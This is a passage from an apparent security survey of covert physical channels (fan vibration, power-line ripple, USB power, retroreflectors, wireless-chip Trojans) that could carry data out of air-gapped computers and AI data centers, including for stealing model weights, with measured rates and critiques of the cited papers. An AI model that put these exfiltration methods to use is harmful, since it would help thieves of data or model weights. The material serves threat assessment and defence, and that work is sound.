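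The channel carried 0.5 bit/s. For 1.5 of the two seconds each bit took, the fan ran at an intermediate speed that separated one bit from the next. Most of the results show no errors, at distances up to 160 cm for one computer and 110 cm for another. However, most of the nonzero error rates correspond to one or three wrong bits out of 37, so each test was probably a single short message. Zero errors in 37 bits is still compatible with a true error rate of several per cent.

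Guri controlled the fan through a Raspberry Pi wired to it inside the case, so the experiment did not show that malware alone can send data to a phone through fan vibrations. Software can set fan speeds on many computers, but the processor's fan shook the machine so little that the phone had to lie on the case or within 5 cm of it. Results also varied with the table and the phone's position on it.

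The table pairs rates and distances from the same tests where the papers allow it.

| Channel | Source | Data rate | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between PCs | Guri | 1–8 bits per hour | up to 40 cm | Neighbouring PC |
| Heat from air conditioning (inwards) | Mirsky and colleagues | 40 bits per hour | 3 m | PC |
| Magnetic field, processor | Guri and colleagues | 1 bit/s | 1 m | Laboratory magnetometer |
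| Magnetic field, processor | Guri and colleagues | 5 bit/s | up to 3 cm | Phone |
| Magnetic field, processor | Guri and colleagues | 0.2 bit/s | 10 cm | Phone |
| Magnetic field, hard drive | Matyunin and colleagues | 0.07–2 bit/s | up to 12 cm | Phone |
| Magnetic field, video playback | Ji et al. | 8.9 bit/s | about 6 cm | Phone |
| Vibration, case fan | Guri | 0.5 bit/s | 1.1–1.6 m | Phone on the same table |

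Soft mounts under a computer block fast vibrations and let slow ones through, much as a metal shield does with magnetic fields. A mount that resonates at 10 Hz would reduce a 50 Hz vibration to about 4% of its strength but would not weaken anything below about 14 Hz. Malware could get under that limit by slowing the fan to about 850 revolutions per minute, but the shaking force is proportional to the square of the speed, so it would be only about a tenth as strong as at 2,600. Ultrasonic transducers planted against metal work at far higher frequencies and can send much more data through a solid wall.

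## Power lines and current draw

A shielded metal room still needs electricity, and its power cable can carry a signal out of the room. Any computer's activity causes small changes in the current or voltage on the wires that power it, which engineers call conducted emissions. An attacker can detect them by clamping a sensor around a power cable or plugging a device into a socket on the same wiring.

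### How the workload reaches the wiring

Malware that varies the processor's load, as COVID-bit and *ODINI* do, also varies the current in the mains cable. An extra 50 W of load draws about 0.23 amperes more from a 220 V socket. Slow changes in workload reach the cable almost in full, but fast ones arrive as a faint ripple because capacitors in the power supply store a little energy and smooth them out.

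The power supply also adds its own ripple to the current. Most modern computers contain a power factor correction circuit, which switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second to make the current follow the smooth rise and fall of the mains voltage. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, measured this ripple on real servers and found that it grows with the server's power use. Because wires have resistance, the ripple in one computer's current also produces a tiny voltage ripple at other sockets on the same wiring.

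Malware can therefore signal by starting and stopping work in a fast rhythm, which creates a ripple, or by making the supply's existing ripple stronger and weaker. Ordinary product rules don't prevent either method, because US limits on conducted emissions start at 150 kHz or higher and both signals lie below that.

### PowerHammer at the cable and at the panel

Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used the fast rhythm in *PowerHammer*. Their malware ran with an ordinary user's privileges. The receiver was a current clamp, a ring that closes around a cable and senses its current without cutting it. They connected the clamp to a laptop's audio input, which has a usual limit of 24 kHz.

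With a current clamp on the sending computer's own power cable, a desktop sent 1,000 bit/s with no errors. A 12-core IBM server sent 100 bit/s without errors and 200 bit/s with just under 1% of the bits wrong, but at 500 bit/s the error rate was 26%. At higher frequencies the server's signal was 15 dB weaker than the desktop's. Each packet carried 32 bits of data in 44 transmitted bits, so 1,000 bit/s means about 730 bit/s of useful data.

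(Guri and colleagues also claim 4,000 bit/s by using eight tones instead of two. Their own formula gives 3,000 bit/s for those settings, and it also requires a band 35 kHz wide, more than their receiver could record. They give no error rate, so 1,000 bit/s is the figure to use.)

The second place was the building's electrical panel, where one line feeds from a few to several dozen circuits. The desktop sent 3 bit/s to the panel without errors, 5 bit/s with 1% of the bits wrong and 10 bit/s with 4.2% wrong. The 10 bit/s in the abstract is more than this channel delivers. If the errors are independent, only about one packet in six arrives intact at that speed, which leaves roughly 1 bit/s of useful data, compared with about 2 bit/s when sending at 3 or 5 bit/s. Ideal error correction could raise the useful rate at 10 bit/s to about 7.5 bit/s, but the packets contained only a check for errors.

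Guri and colleagues attribute the lower speed at the panel mainly to noise. The line there carries the current of every computer, lamp and television that shares it. Distance matters little, because building wiring weakens signals at these frequencies by only about 10 dB per kilometre.

The desktop's signal was also much weaker at the panel, at 0.3 milliamperes compared with more than 20 milliamperes at the computer's own cable in tests at similar frequencies. Noise would not reduce the signal's strength, and a few dozen metres of wire would reduce it by less than 1 dB. Other equipment on the same circuit probably absorbed most of the signal, because the capacitors at the input of a power supply give fast-changing current an easier path than the long run back to the panel. If so, a busier building would both add noise and weaken the signal.

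Other programs on the sending computer also interfered. Playing a video or running a backup reduced the signal by at least a quarter, and heavy calculation sharply raised the error rate.

### Listening from another socket

Both PowerHammer positions require access to a particular cable or panel. In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2020) instead put the receiver at an ordinary wall socket and signalled by varying the strength of the power supply's ripple. Their receiver was an oscilloscope, but they note that the necessary electronics would fit inside a phone charger.

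A Dell server sent 28.48 bit/s without errors to a socket in another room, 27.4 m away. A Dell desktop achieved the same rate over about 17 m in a laboratory with more than 30 other computers running. These results are better than PowerHammer's at the panel because each power supply switches at a slightly different frequency, so the receiver can use a band only 60 Hz wide around one computer's frequency and filter out nearly everything else on the line.

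The results varied with the power supply. The bit error rate was 8% to 10% for an Acer desktop and two custom-built machines, and 16% for an iMac even when it sent more slowly. Shao and colleagues count only the correct bits in their data rates, which gives the Acer 25.6 bit/s. But a receiver cannot identify the correct bits, and with ideal error correction the Acer would deliver about 15 bit/s.

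The power supply also limits the speed, because its power factor correction circuit adjusts slowly by design. Reacting within a single mains cycle would distort the current that the circuit is supposed to keep smooth. Each bit lasted 33 milliseconds, or two cycles of the 60 Hz mains. Shao and colleagues suggest that malware with access to the supply's control software could make the circuit respond faster, but they did not test this.

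Several computers can send data over the same wiring. In one test, four computers sent data to a single receiver with error rates of 0%, 0%, 1.1% and 6.8%. However, each sent just one 100-bit frame, and the frames went out at different times, so the test is weak evidence of how well the receiver would handle continuous overlapping transmissions. Shao and colleagues estimate that the available frequencies have room for up to 200 computers. The total would be about 5.7 kbit/s if no two power supplies interfered, but they expect some overlap even with a few tens of computers.

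The signal normally stays within one building, because filters usually separate the power networks of different buildings.

### From inside a virtual machine

A hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, regularly interrupts each one, which disturbs fast signals. When Guri and colleagues ran PowerHammer inside a virtual machine, it could produce strong signals only up to 7 kHz, instead of 24 kHz. Noise had already ruled out frequencies below 5 kHz, which left only the band from 5 to 7 kHz. That band would allow about 180 bit/s by their formula for frequency bandwidth, but they did not measure the actual rate.

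Slow signals avoid the interruptions. In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) switched a virtual machine between full load and idle once a second. The machine ran on one of several servers in a rack, and the receiver was in a nearby outlet on the same circuit breaker. A peak appeared in the power line's frequency spectrum whenever the machine was idle and vanished when it was busy. Because they could read the pattern by eye, they conclude that the channel can carry at least 1 bit/s.

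Their paper also gives a theoretical maximum of 7.63 bit/s, which their method could not reach. This figure comes from an analysis that examines the signal in 1.3-second windows, each starting a tenth of a window after the last. At that rate, each window would contain about ten bits mixed together. Without overlap, the same analysis yields 0.76 bit/s. Shorter windows allow higher speeds but tolerate less noise.

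The noise tests have a similar weakness. Wolf and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy even with the signal 8 dB below the noise, but they added artificial noise to recordings of a machine that was either constantly busy or constantly idle. They did not collect enough data to evaluate real noise, which would come from other servers in the rack.

The cause of the signal is also uncertain. The ripple from power factor correction grows with load, whereas this peak disappeared under load. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the fans in the power supplies speed up and shift the peak above the recorded frequency range. If so, the fans' response time would limit the channel.

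### USB power

SPECTER uses USB rather than the mains. On Windows, the malware disables and re-enables a connected device, and on Linux it changes the device's power-saving settings. Both operations require administrator rights, which the mains channels from Guri's and Shao's groups do not. Choi and colleagues claim only that these operations change how the device behaves, not that they physically cut its power.

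An app on a charging phone can read the bits from the phone's battery status without special privileges. An observer can also watch the charging symbol, which is how the team read the data from an iPhone. Both the iPhone and the Android phone received data slightly faster from the Windows laptop than from the Linux desktop.

Devices without a battery have to show the change another way. On Windows, the mouse light was the fastest, and a webcam and a USB hub each gave 0.25 bit/s. A keyboard showed no reliable change, and a wireless headset's adapter kept playing sound after the malware had disabled it. None of the five devices worked on the Linux desktop. Choi and colleagues did not measure error rates for any of these combinations.

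Earlier work used a similar link in the opposite direction. According to Choi and colleagues, malware on a phone can signal to a compromised charger at up to 10 bit/s by varying the phone's power use.

The table lists the main results.

| Channel | Source | Data rate | Receiver | Bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, own power cable | Guri and colleagues | 1,000 bit/s | Current clamp | None |
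| Server, own power cable | Guri and colleagues | 100 bit/s | Current clamp | None |
| Desktop, electrical panel | Guri and colleagues | 5 bit/s | Current clamp | 1% |
| Server, wall socket 27.4 m away | Shao and colleagues | 28 bit/s | Voltage sensor | None |
| Virtual machine, outlet on the rack's circuit | Wolf and colleagues | 1 bit/s | Voltage sensor | Not measured |
| USB, charging phone | Choi and colleagues | 0.2–0.25 bit/s | Phone app or observer | Not measured |
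| USB, mouse | Choi and colleagues | 1 bit/s | Observer or camera | Not measured |

### The power supply of an AI data center

Electricity enters a data center from the utility's feed and passes through transformers. It then goes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails, and then to distribution units that feed the racks. An attacker could monitor the line at any of these stages, and the signal changes at each one.

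The closest measurement comes from Islam and Ren, who tested whether one customer in a shared data center could track the power use of others. They ran 13 ordinary servers on a single rack distribution unit behind a UPS for 12 hours, with workloads modelled on records from Facebook, Baidu and others. The strength of the ripple from the servers' power supplies tracked each customer's power use with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.98. The voltage itself was useless because the UPS's output drifted by as much as 5 V, while changes in the servers' load moved it by only a few thousandths of a volt.

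This side channel revealed the total load of groups of servers, not data, but it shows that information about the workload survives on a rack's shared wiring. AI hardware may leak less of it through the ripple. Islam and Ren point out that servers drawing around 1 kW or more often use two power factor correction circuits that switch in turn, which makes the ripple smaller and spreads it over a wider band. In racks where many servers share power supplies, the ripple would reflect the load of the whole group.

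The ripple is unlikely to get past the UPS. Shao and colleagues list powering a computer through a UPS as a way to keep its ripple out of the building's wiring. Many large UPS units convert incoming current to direct current and generate fresh alternating current for the servers, so the ripple has no direct path back to the feed. But the UPS still has to draw as much energy as the servers use, so slower changes in total load should pass through, though batteries or capacitors that smooth the load would remove some of them. A signal at the feed would therefore have to be slow.

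Fluctuations in the load of other racks would obscure a signal sent through one rack's power draw. Suppose a facility draws 100 MW, malware raises and lowers the load of one 100 kW rack by 25 kW, and the rest of the facility's load fluctuates randomly by about 1 MW in a band 1 Hz wide. The signal is then 32 dB below the noise, and the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a capacity of about 0.0009 bit/s, or 78 bits per day. Ten racks acting in step would increase the signal's amplitude tenfold and its power a hundredfold, raising the capacity to about 7,500 bits per day. These inputs are illustrative, but the capacity depends heavily on how much of the facility the malware controls.

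During AI training, thousands of accelerators in a data center usually alternate in sync between calculating and exchanging results, so the power draw of many racks rises and falls together. These swings could mask a single rack's signal, but if they are very regular, a receiver could subtract part of them. Malware that controlled the whole training job could encode its signal in the swings, but this would disturb a job that engineers watch closely.

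Islam and Ren measured on the servers' side of the UPS, and none of the experiments described here used AI accelerators. These experiments therefore don't show how quickly an AI rack's power supplies follow a change in load, or how much of that change reaches the utility's side of the UPS and transformers.

An attacker would get a much stronger signal inside the machine hall, but somebody would have to install a sensor there. Many rack distribution units measure their power use and report it over a management network, so an attacker who had broken into that network could use these readings instead of installing a sensor. If the units report once a second and each bit has to last for two readings, the limit is half a bit per second per rack. The attacker would still need a way to get the readings out of the building.

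## Planted hardware and retroreflectors

Malware alone is limited to the parts already in a computer, but an attacker who can carry a device into the building, or alter one before delivery, can choose the parts.

Under the Shannon–Hartley formula, a channel's capacity depends on its frequency bandwidth and signal power, and the designer of planted hardware can increase both. Laptop speakers offer a near-ultrasonic band about 6 kHz wide, while an ultrasonic transducer (a component that converts electrical signals into vibration, or the reverse) can cover hundreds of kilohertz. The designer can also choose a radio frequency that suits a small antenna. COVID-bit's power circuits radiate below 60 kHz, where a quarter-wavelength antenna would be more than a kilometre long. In the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band, it would be about 3 cm long and fit inside a plug. A Wi-Fi transmitter also radiates up to about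 a tenth of a watt, while regulators keep a computer's accidental emissions millions of times weaker at any one frequency.

An implant's own circuits control its timing, so it avoids the operating-system delays that slow many software-only senders. But somebody has to install it, and an inspector might find it.

### Links built for the job

Engineers have built fast links through air, metal and water for ordinary purposes such as reading sensors inside sealed tanks. MIRI's survey collects their results:

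| Path | Data rate | Distance or thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m |
| Ultrasound through air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m |
| Ultrasound through steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | 63.5 mm |
| Ultrasound through aluminium | 2 Mbit/s | 50 mm |
| Ultrasound through steel, water and steel | 4 Mbit/s | Not stated |
| Ultrasound through steel, fluid and steel | 19.2 kbit/s | Two 5 mm plates, 100 mm of fluid |

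Jiang and Wright (2017) built ultrasonic links through air at frequencies from 55 to 400 kHz. At 6 m, these links carried data about a thousand times faster than the best loudspeaker link in *MOSQUITO* did at 3 m. Airborne ultrasound escapes poorly from a metal enclosure because a single metal panel weakens it by roughly 88 dB.

Lawry and colleagues (2013) avoided that loss by attaching their transducers directly to the steel. All the experiments through solid metal used coupling gel on clean, flat surfaces, so an attacker would need someone to attach a device to each side of the wall. With that access, a steel wall that blocks almost all radio signals can carry more data than any software-only channel in the earlier sections.

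Power-line modems, which extend home networks over mains wiring, send at least several megabits per second. PowerHammer reached 1 kbit/s on a computer's own power cable. A modem hidden in a server's power supply would send data much faster over the rack's wiring, but its signal, like the ripple from ordinary power supplies, would probably not get past the UPS. The receiver would therefore most likely have to be inside the building too.

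Cooling water conducts electricity slightly, so it could also carry a signal. MIRI calculates that a 10 millivolt signal through two metres of treated water could carry 1.5 Mbit/s, although its stated signal, noise and bandwidth give about 1.1 Mbit/s. MIRI's cautious estimate is hundreds of kilobits per second. The survey cites no measurement of such a link.

An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and can be hidden inside almost any solid object. The transceivers that link AI servers run at 200 or 400 Gbit/s. A hidden fibre that runs all the way out of the building is a network cable, so the difficulty is laying it rather than reaching a high data rate.

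An attacker might also use a fibre that is already installed. Commercial instruments can detect vibrations along kilometres of ordinary fibre, so a hidden transducer could vibrate a legitimate cable while someone monitors the far end. MIRI describes an instrument with a bandwidth of 50 kHz and infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB for a sound source in the air 2 m away. That gives a capacity of about 415 kbit/s, or about 910 kbit/s if direct contact with the fibre adds another 30 dB. MIRI expects purpose-built equipment to reach megabits per second.

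### The carved seal in Moscow

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. The carving contained a microphone and hung in the ambassador's residence, Spaso House, until 1952.

The microphone worked only when Soviet agents in a van outside aimed a radio beam at it, according to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum page from the US signals intelligence agency. A metal chamber inside the carving reflected part of the beam. Speech in the room moved a thin diaphragm in the chamber, which changed the reflection, and the agents recovered the speech from those changes. The device had no power source or wires of its own, which gave it a virtually unlimited life, according to Crypto Museum, a website about cipher and spying equipment.

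According to Atlas Obscura, the Americans became suspicious in the early 1950s, when British and American radio operators monitoring Soviet military traffic happened to pick up voices that seemed to belong to their own diplomats. George Kennan, who arrived as ambassador in 1952, also had reason to worry because the house had just been redecorated. ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010) quotes his remark that diplomats in Moscow had long assumed that most walls "had ears". Several searches of the house found nothing.

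Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, finally found the device by tracing its signal while Kennan read aloud from a document that the department had already published. *Great Seal Bug Part 4* reproduces the department's account of the search. The reading presumably persuaded the listeners to keep their beam on. According to NSA's *“The Thing” and I*, Bezjian slept with the device under his pillow that night, then dismantled the wall to look for others and found none. A declassified FBI report on the NSA website records that the bureau received the device on 15 September 1952, with orders to study it and develop countermeasures.

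### The typewriters

According to Crypto Museum, French intelligence found a bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983 and told the Americans. The NSA then examined the machines at the US embassy in an operation it called GUNMAN, and on 23 July 1984 it found implants in the typewriters.

The official history is *Learning from the Enemy*, by the NSA historian Maneki. According to a passage from it quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024), the KGB began installing miniature eavesdropping equipment and burst transmitters in 1976 in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The operation lasted eight years.

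A Selectric prints with a small ball that turns to the right character before it strikes the paper. The implant recorded the ball's position, according to LinuxSecurity's *How Soviets used IBM Selectric keyloggers to spy on US diplomats*. The implant's circuits filled a metal bar that ran the length of the typewriter, and only an X-ray could reveal them.

A burst transmitter stores data and sends it quickly, so it is silent most of the time and a radio sweep can easily miss it. Someone who types five characters a second on an 88-character machine produces about 32 bits per second. A 10 kbit/s transmitter could send a minute of that typing, about 2,000 bits, in a fifth of a second. Some of the software-only channels in earlier sections are fast enough to keep up with a typist, but the KGB's implant needed no computer and copied the text before anyone could encrypt it.

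The Soviets planted bugs in buildings as well as in gifts and office machines. The Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* describes 40 microphones that the Americans found in an embassy wall in 1964, and a new embassy building whose precast concrete was found in the 1980s to be full of bugs. After years of debate, the State Department decided to tear down the new building's top two floors.

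### How a retroreflector works

The Great Seal bug was a retroreflector, an implant that modulates a radio beam aimed at it from outside instead of transmitting its own signal. *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the seal to the ANT catalogue, a leaked set of NSA documents from 2008. The catalogue describes retroreflectors that reveal a device's approximate position, pick up sound, or recover the picture from a VGA video cable. In 2014 Michael Ossmann presented homemade versions that read a VGA cable, a keyboard cable and a slow USB link, and several university teams have built others since.

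Any antenna reflects part of the radio wave that reaches it, and the amount depends on what is connected to its terminals. Engineers describe this by the reflection coefficient:

Γ = (Z_load − Z_ant*) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

Γ is the reflection coefficient, Z_ant is the antenna's impedance (its resistance to alternating current, including effects on timing), and Z_load is the impedance of whatever is attached to it. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the part of the impedance that affects timing. Γ is 0 when the load matches the antenna, which then absorbs as much as it can and reflects nothing. Leaving the terminals open makes Γ equal to 1, and the antenna reflects fully.

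A retroreflector switches its antenna between two loads in step with the data, much as contactless tags do. The usual design connects a transistor to a cable's signal wire and uses a piece of the cable's metal shielding as the antenna. A one on the wire turns the transistor on and a zero turns it off, so the strength of the reflection follows the data. The attacker aims a steady beam at the cable, records the echo and reads the ones and zeros from it.

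Real implants never reach the ideal values of 0 and 1. Their echo is also mixed with much stronger reflections from walls and furniture and with the beam leaking directly from the transmitting antenna into the receiving one. The attacker has to detect a small variation in a large constant signal that can overload the receiver.

Retroreflectors are hard to find because they can be a few millimetres across, need no battery or power supply, and transmit nothing of their own. A sweep for radio signals will miss them unless the attacker's beam is on. The beam is detectable, but the attacker decides when to use it.

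The price of this stealth is range. The beam weakens on the way to the implant and the echo weakens again on the way back, as the radar equation describes:

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

P_r is the received power, P_t the transmitted power, G the gain of the two identical antennas (how strongly they concentrate the beam), λ the wavelength, σ the implant's apparent size to the radar and R the distance. Received power falls with the fourth power of R, so doubling the distance weakens the signal by 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for an ordinary transmitter. The radar signal also crosses any wall twice, so a wall that weakens a transmitter's signal by 30 dB weakens a retroreflector's by 60 dB.

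### Reading Ethernet through a cable

Earlier retroreflectors that read digital links handled at most about two million symbols (signal states on the wire) per second. Granier and colleagues attacked 100BASE-TX, the 100 Mbit/s version of Ethernet, which sends 125 million. This link uses three voltage levels instead of two, so the usual transistor would lose information. They replaced it with two tiny diodes and two resistors, which respond to a voltage between the wires in either direction. The direction does not matter, because 100BASE-TX encodes a one as a change of level and a zero as no change. A 15 cm strip of copper tape on each side of the circuit served as the antenna.

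The link also scrambles its data, but by a published rule whose output repeats every 2,047 bits. An idle link sends only ones, so an eavesdropper can work out the scrambler's state from 11 consecutive bits. The team averaged 11 such estimates to cope with reception errors. Such scrambling therefore offers little protection when the signal is clear enough.

In an ordinary office, with the antennas 3 m away, an unobstructed view and a beam of about 20 milliwatts, fewer than 10% of the bits were wrong. Granier and colleagues call this near-complete recovery, which overstates the result. Their example packet has about 1% of its bits wrong, and at that rate a full-size 1,500-byte packet would contain about 120 errors. The addresses and the team's repeated test pattern are still legible in the example, but errors at this rate would do much more damage to an encrypted file.

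The demonstration also captured only short snapshots. The receiver took 1.6 billion samples per second, and the team reported that its memory filled in about 2 milliseconds. Continuous recording would need better equipment but no new principle.

Distance is more of a problem. The team calculates that moving from 3 m to 6 m would need 16 times the power, about 320 milliwatts. By the same fourth-power rule, 30 m would need 200 watts. Larger antennas would reduce the power needed because they strengthen both the beam and the echo. Dishes about 1.5 m wide could cut the 200 watts to well under one watt, but they would be hard to hide, and the receiver would still have to cope with the strong constant reflection.

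This implant does not suit the main links of an AI cluster. The receiver needs a frequency bandwidth at least equal to the symbol rate, and those links send tens of billions of symbols per second on each lane, often over optical fibre. Servers usually also have a slower copper port for management. The implant can force a gigabit port down to 100 Mbit/s by taking over the wires that the slower speed does not use, but software at either end can detect the drop.

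Encryption on such a port would hide legitimate traffic, but malware on the server could still send stolen data through the port in any form. The malware could also add error correction, which the eavesdropper otherwise has to do without. At a 10% error rate, ideal correction would leave roughly half of the link's 100 Mbit/s, so an implant in one cable would carry data out far faster than TrojPix did, though over a much shorter distance.

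### Injecting radio energy without an implant

Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, also aim a radio beam at the target, but they plant nothing. They exploit the fact that amplifiers, power converters and similar parts are slightly nonlinear, meaning that doubling the input does not exactly double the output. A nonlinear part adds, among other things, a term proportional to the square of its input. If the input is the sum of a secret signal V_s and an injected radio signal V_c, the square contains

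(V_s + V_c)² = V_s² + V_c² + 2 V_s V_c

The last term is the radio signal, whose strength varies in step with the secret. The audio signal in a headphone cable changes far too slowly to radiate well by itself. The multiplication shifts it to the frequency of the injected signal, which the attacker chooses so that the device's wiring works as an antenna. When the team injected no signal, they found no trace of the secret signals up to 2 GHz.

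Yan and colleagues tested 11 household devices, including headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. They recovered audible speech from two models of wireless headphones at up to 30 m, using a $415 amplifier and a 10-watt beam. With their standard beam of about 63 milliwatts, the greatest distance for either model was 6 m, where they detected a steady test tone in 5 of 30 trials. Speech was harder to recover, and at 5 m the score for correctly recovered words from one of the headphones was only 4.4%. They provide recordings from the 30 m test but no word score.

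With the antennas in the next room, a little over a metre away and behind 30 cm of concrete, the team recovered an intelligible sentence from a video call. Microphones were much harder to attack, with a range of about 30 cm, because their signals are hundreds of times weaker than those in headphones. Twisting a USB speaker's wires together reduced the leak by 10.7 dB.

This is a side channel, since nothing inside the device deliberately sends data. But a computer's power supply contains the same kinds of nonlinear parts as the lamps, so the beam might also pick up the slow power variations that COVID-bit and PowerHammer create on purpose. The team did not test this. If it worked, it would extend the range of those channels, but the original signal's narrow bandwidth would still limit their speed.

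### A Trojan in the wireless chip

The implant most relevant to AI model theft is built into the chip during design or manufacture. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) considers a small Wi-Fi device that runs an AI model. The attacker is the chip's designer or manufacturer, or someone who has recruited one of them. The attacker adds a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that reads the model's weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal transmissions.

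Every Wi-Fi frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The pattern uses 12 frequencies, and a Trojan in the transmitter's circuit uses eight of them to send one stolen byte per frame. It leaves a frequency at normal strength for a zero and weakens it by 15% for a one. Ordinary receivers discard the pattern after using it, and their error rate did not change. The attacker can be anywhere within Wi-Fi range and uses a receiver modified to keep the pattern. The Trojan increased the logic in the transmitter's circuit by only about 1%.

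At full traffic, one frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, which gives 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kbit/s. The largest model in the tests, a 22 MB image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large, would take about 1 hour 58 minutes to send. The smallest, a 61-kilobyte handwriting recogniser, would take 20 seconds. Even MobileNetV3-Large has only about 5.5 million weights, while a mid-sized language model has tens of billions.

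The times also assume a signal 30 dB above the noise. At 20 dB, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, which ruined every model except the smallest. MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy at an error rate below one in ten million, or fewer than about 18 wrong bits in the whole file. A single wrong bit can change a weight enormously if it falls in the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. The attacker can collect nine copies and take a majority vote on each bit, but that increases the time from two hours to almost 18.

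The prototype ran on two programmable radio boards, one as the victim and one as the attacker. The victim board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the team supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore tested the radio link but not the connection between an accelerator's memory and the transmitter, which the team considers easy for a chip's designer to add. A bigger limitation for an air-gapped cluster is that the Trojan hides its data in a device's legitimate Wi-Fi frames, so it cannot work on a server with no radio.

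### What spies have been caught using

ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware tools for air-gapped networks, some of them 15 years apart. All of them relied on USB drives, and the company found no case of "actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission". It added that there had been alleged sightings, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one.

Most of the tools first infected an internet-connected computer, then waited for somebody to carry a drive between the two networks. A few seemed to rely on someone on site to carry the drive. About half could only bring data out, and most of the others accepted just a small set of commands, such as stealing files whose names matched a pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* covers a later ESET report on GoldenJackal, a group that stole data from European governments'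 air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, also using USB drives.

No public evidence confirms that a software-only physical channel has ever carried data in real espionage. Nobody has confirmed BadBIOS, the best-known candidate.

ESET's review is fairly good evidence that such channels are rare, because a software-only channel needs sending code on the infected machine, and analysts who took the malware apart could have noticed it. But ESET knew three of the 17 tools only from leaked documents and had no samples of them. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, finding no physical channels would be compatible with up to about 16% of such tools using one (at 95% confidence). It is not random, because it contains only operations that somebody discovered, and ESET points out that isolated machines do not send it the reports it relies on to spot new malware.

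Planted hardware has been used in confirmed operations. The two Moscow operations lasted seven and eight years, and in both the first clue came from outside the building.

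## TEMPEST and other emission security standards

The 40 microphones in the wall of the Moscow embassy worried American cipher specialists because a microphone near a cipher machine can pick up the sounds of its moving parts, and an analyst may be able to work out the message from them. The US government already used the cover name TEMPEST for the study and control of such leaks, called compromising emanations, which include radio waves and signals on power lines as well as sound.

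### From Bell Labs to a 50-foot limit

NSA's *TEMPEST*, a 1972 history declassified in 2007, begins during the Second World War with the 131-B2, a Bell Telephone device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teleprinter messages. A Bell researcher testing one noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a voltage spike each time the machine advanced. The spikes were enough to recover the unencrypted message.

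The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such faint signals in the field. To show it was possible, Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour and three or four hours later had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell proposed three remedies: shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its signals with others. Bell built a modified machine with the first two, but the shielding enclosed it so completely that it overheated and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war people forgot the problem, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 by reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line of a 131-B2.

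The NSA's predecessor then issued the first US radiation policy, a letter to signals intelligence sites. Each site had to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teleprinters at once so their signals masked one another, or obtain a waiver. Two hundred feet was the largest distance most stations could control, and nobody had evidence that signals couldn't be intercepted from farther away.

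In late 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory found that it could weaken the signals at their source by running the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Boak (1973), in lectures for NSA newcomers, recalled that signals that had theoretically been readable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet. This is about what physics predicts, since going from 120 volts to one weakens a signal by 42 dB, as much as a radio wave loses when the distance grows about 120-fold.

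The armed services adopted their first joint policy in 1958. They aimed to stop using equipment for classified information if it radiated beyond the area a typical installation physically controlled, which they set at 50 feet. Boak calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary", but designers needed a number to work to. A companion document, NAG-1, gave them curves of permitted emission strength. If a machine exceeded a curve, testers had to assume its signals were detectable beyond 50 feet. Canada and Britain joined the policy in 1959, and the first US national plan for communications security, written that year, extended the concern to all equipment that handled classified information, including computers.

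Many machines in use far exceeded the limit. Emissions from the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter that intelligence agencies wanted to use with their computers, could be read from up to 3,200 feet away. A government committee recommended banning it for classified work overseas and allowing it domestically only for the lowest level of classified information, inside a 400-foot zone. Most users could not afford the fixes, so they stopped using the machines or obtained waivers.

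There was some evidence that others were listening. In 1962 an officer in Japan was checking the 200-foot zone around his cipher centre when he found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport about 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. In the NSA lectures, Boak estimated that foreign services were probably attacking a few US installations, but that any success was fragmentary and came at great cost.

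### Van Eck's television and Kuhn and Anderson's tune

The public learned of the problem in 1985, when Wim van Eck published a demonstration with a modified television set. He replaced the television's synchronization circuits with oscillators he could adjust by hand. When he matched them to the timing of a nearby computer monitor, the television reproduced the monitor's picture from its radio emissions. Armed forces had known of such leaks for decades, and a few open publications had mentioned them since 1967, but van Eck showed that an amateur could exploit them with cheap equipment.

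Van Eck could see only what the computer's user happened to display. In 1998 Kuhn and Anderson, in *Soft Tempest*, changed this by writing software that chose the picture for the sake of its emissions. Their program displayed patterns that made a monitor broadcast a melody, which they heard on a cheap handheld radio throughout their laboratory and in nearby rooms. They estimated that malware could send about 50 bit/s this way to a radio and a cassette recorder costing about $100 in total. They expected a better antenna to reach several hundred metres but did not test one. (TrojPix and TEMPEST-LoRa use the same principle with modern cables and receivers.)

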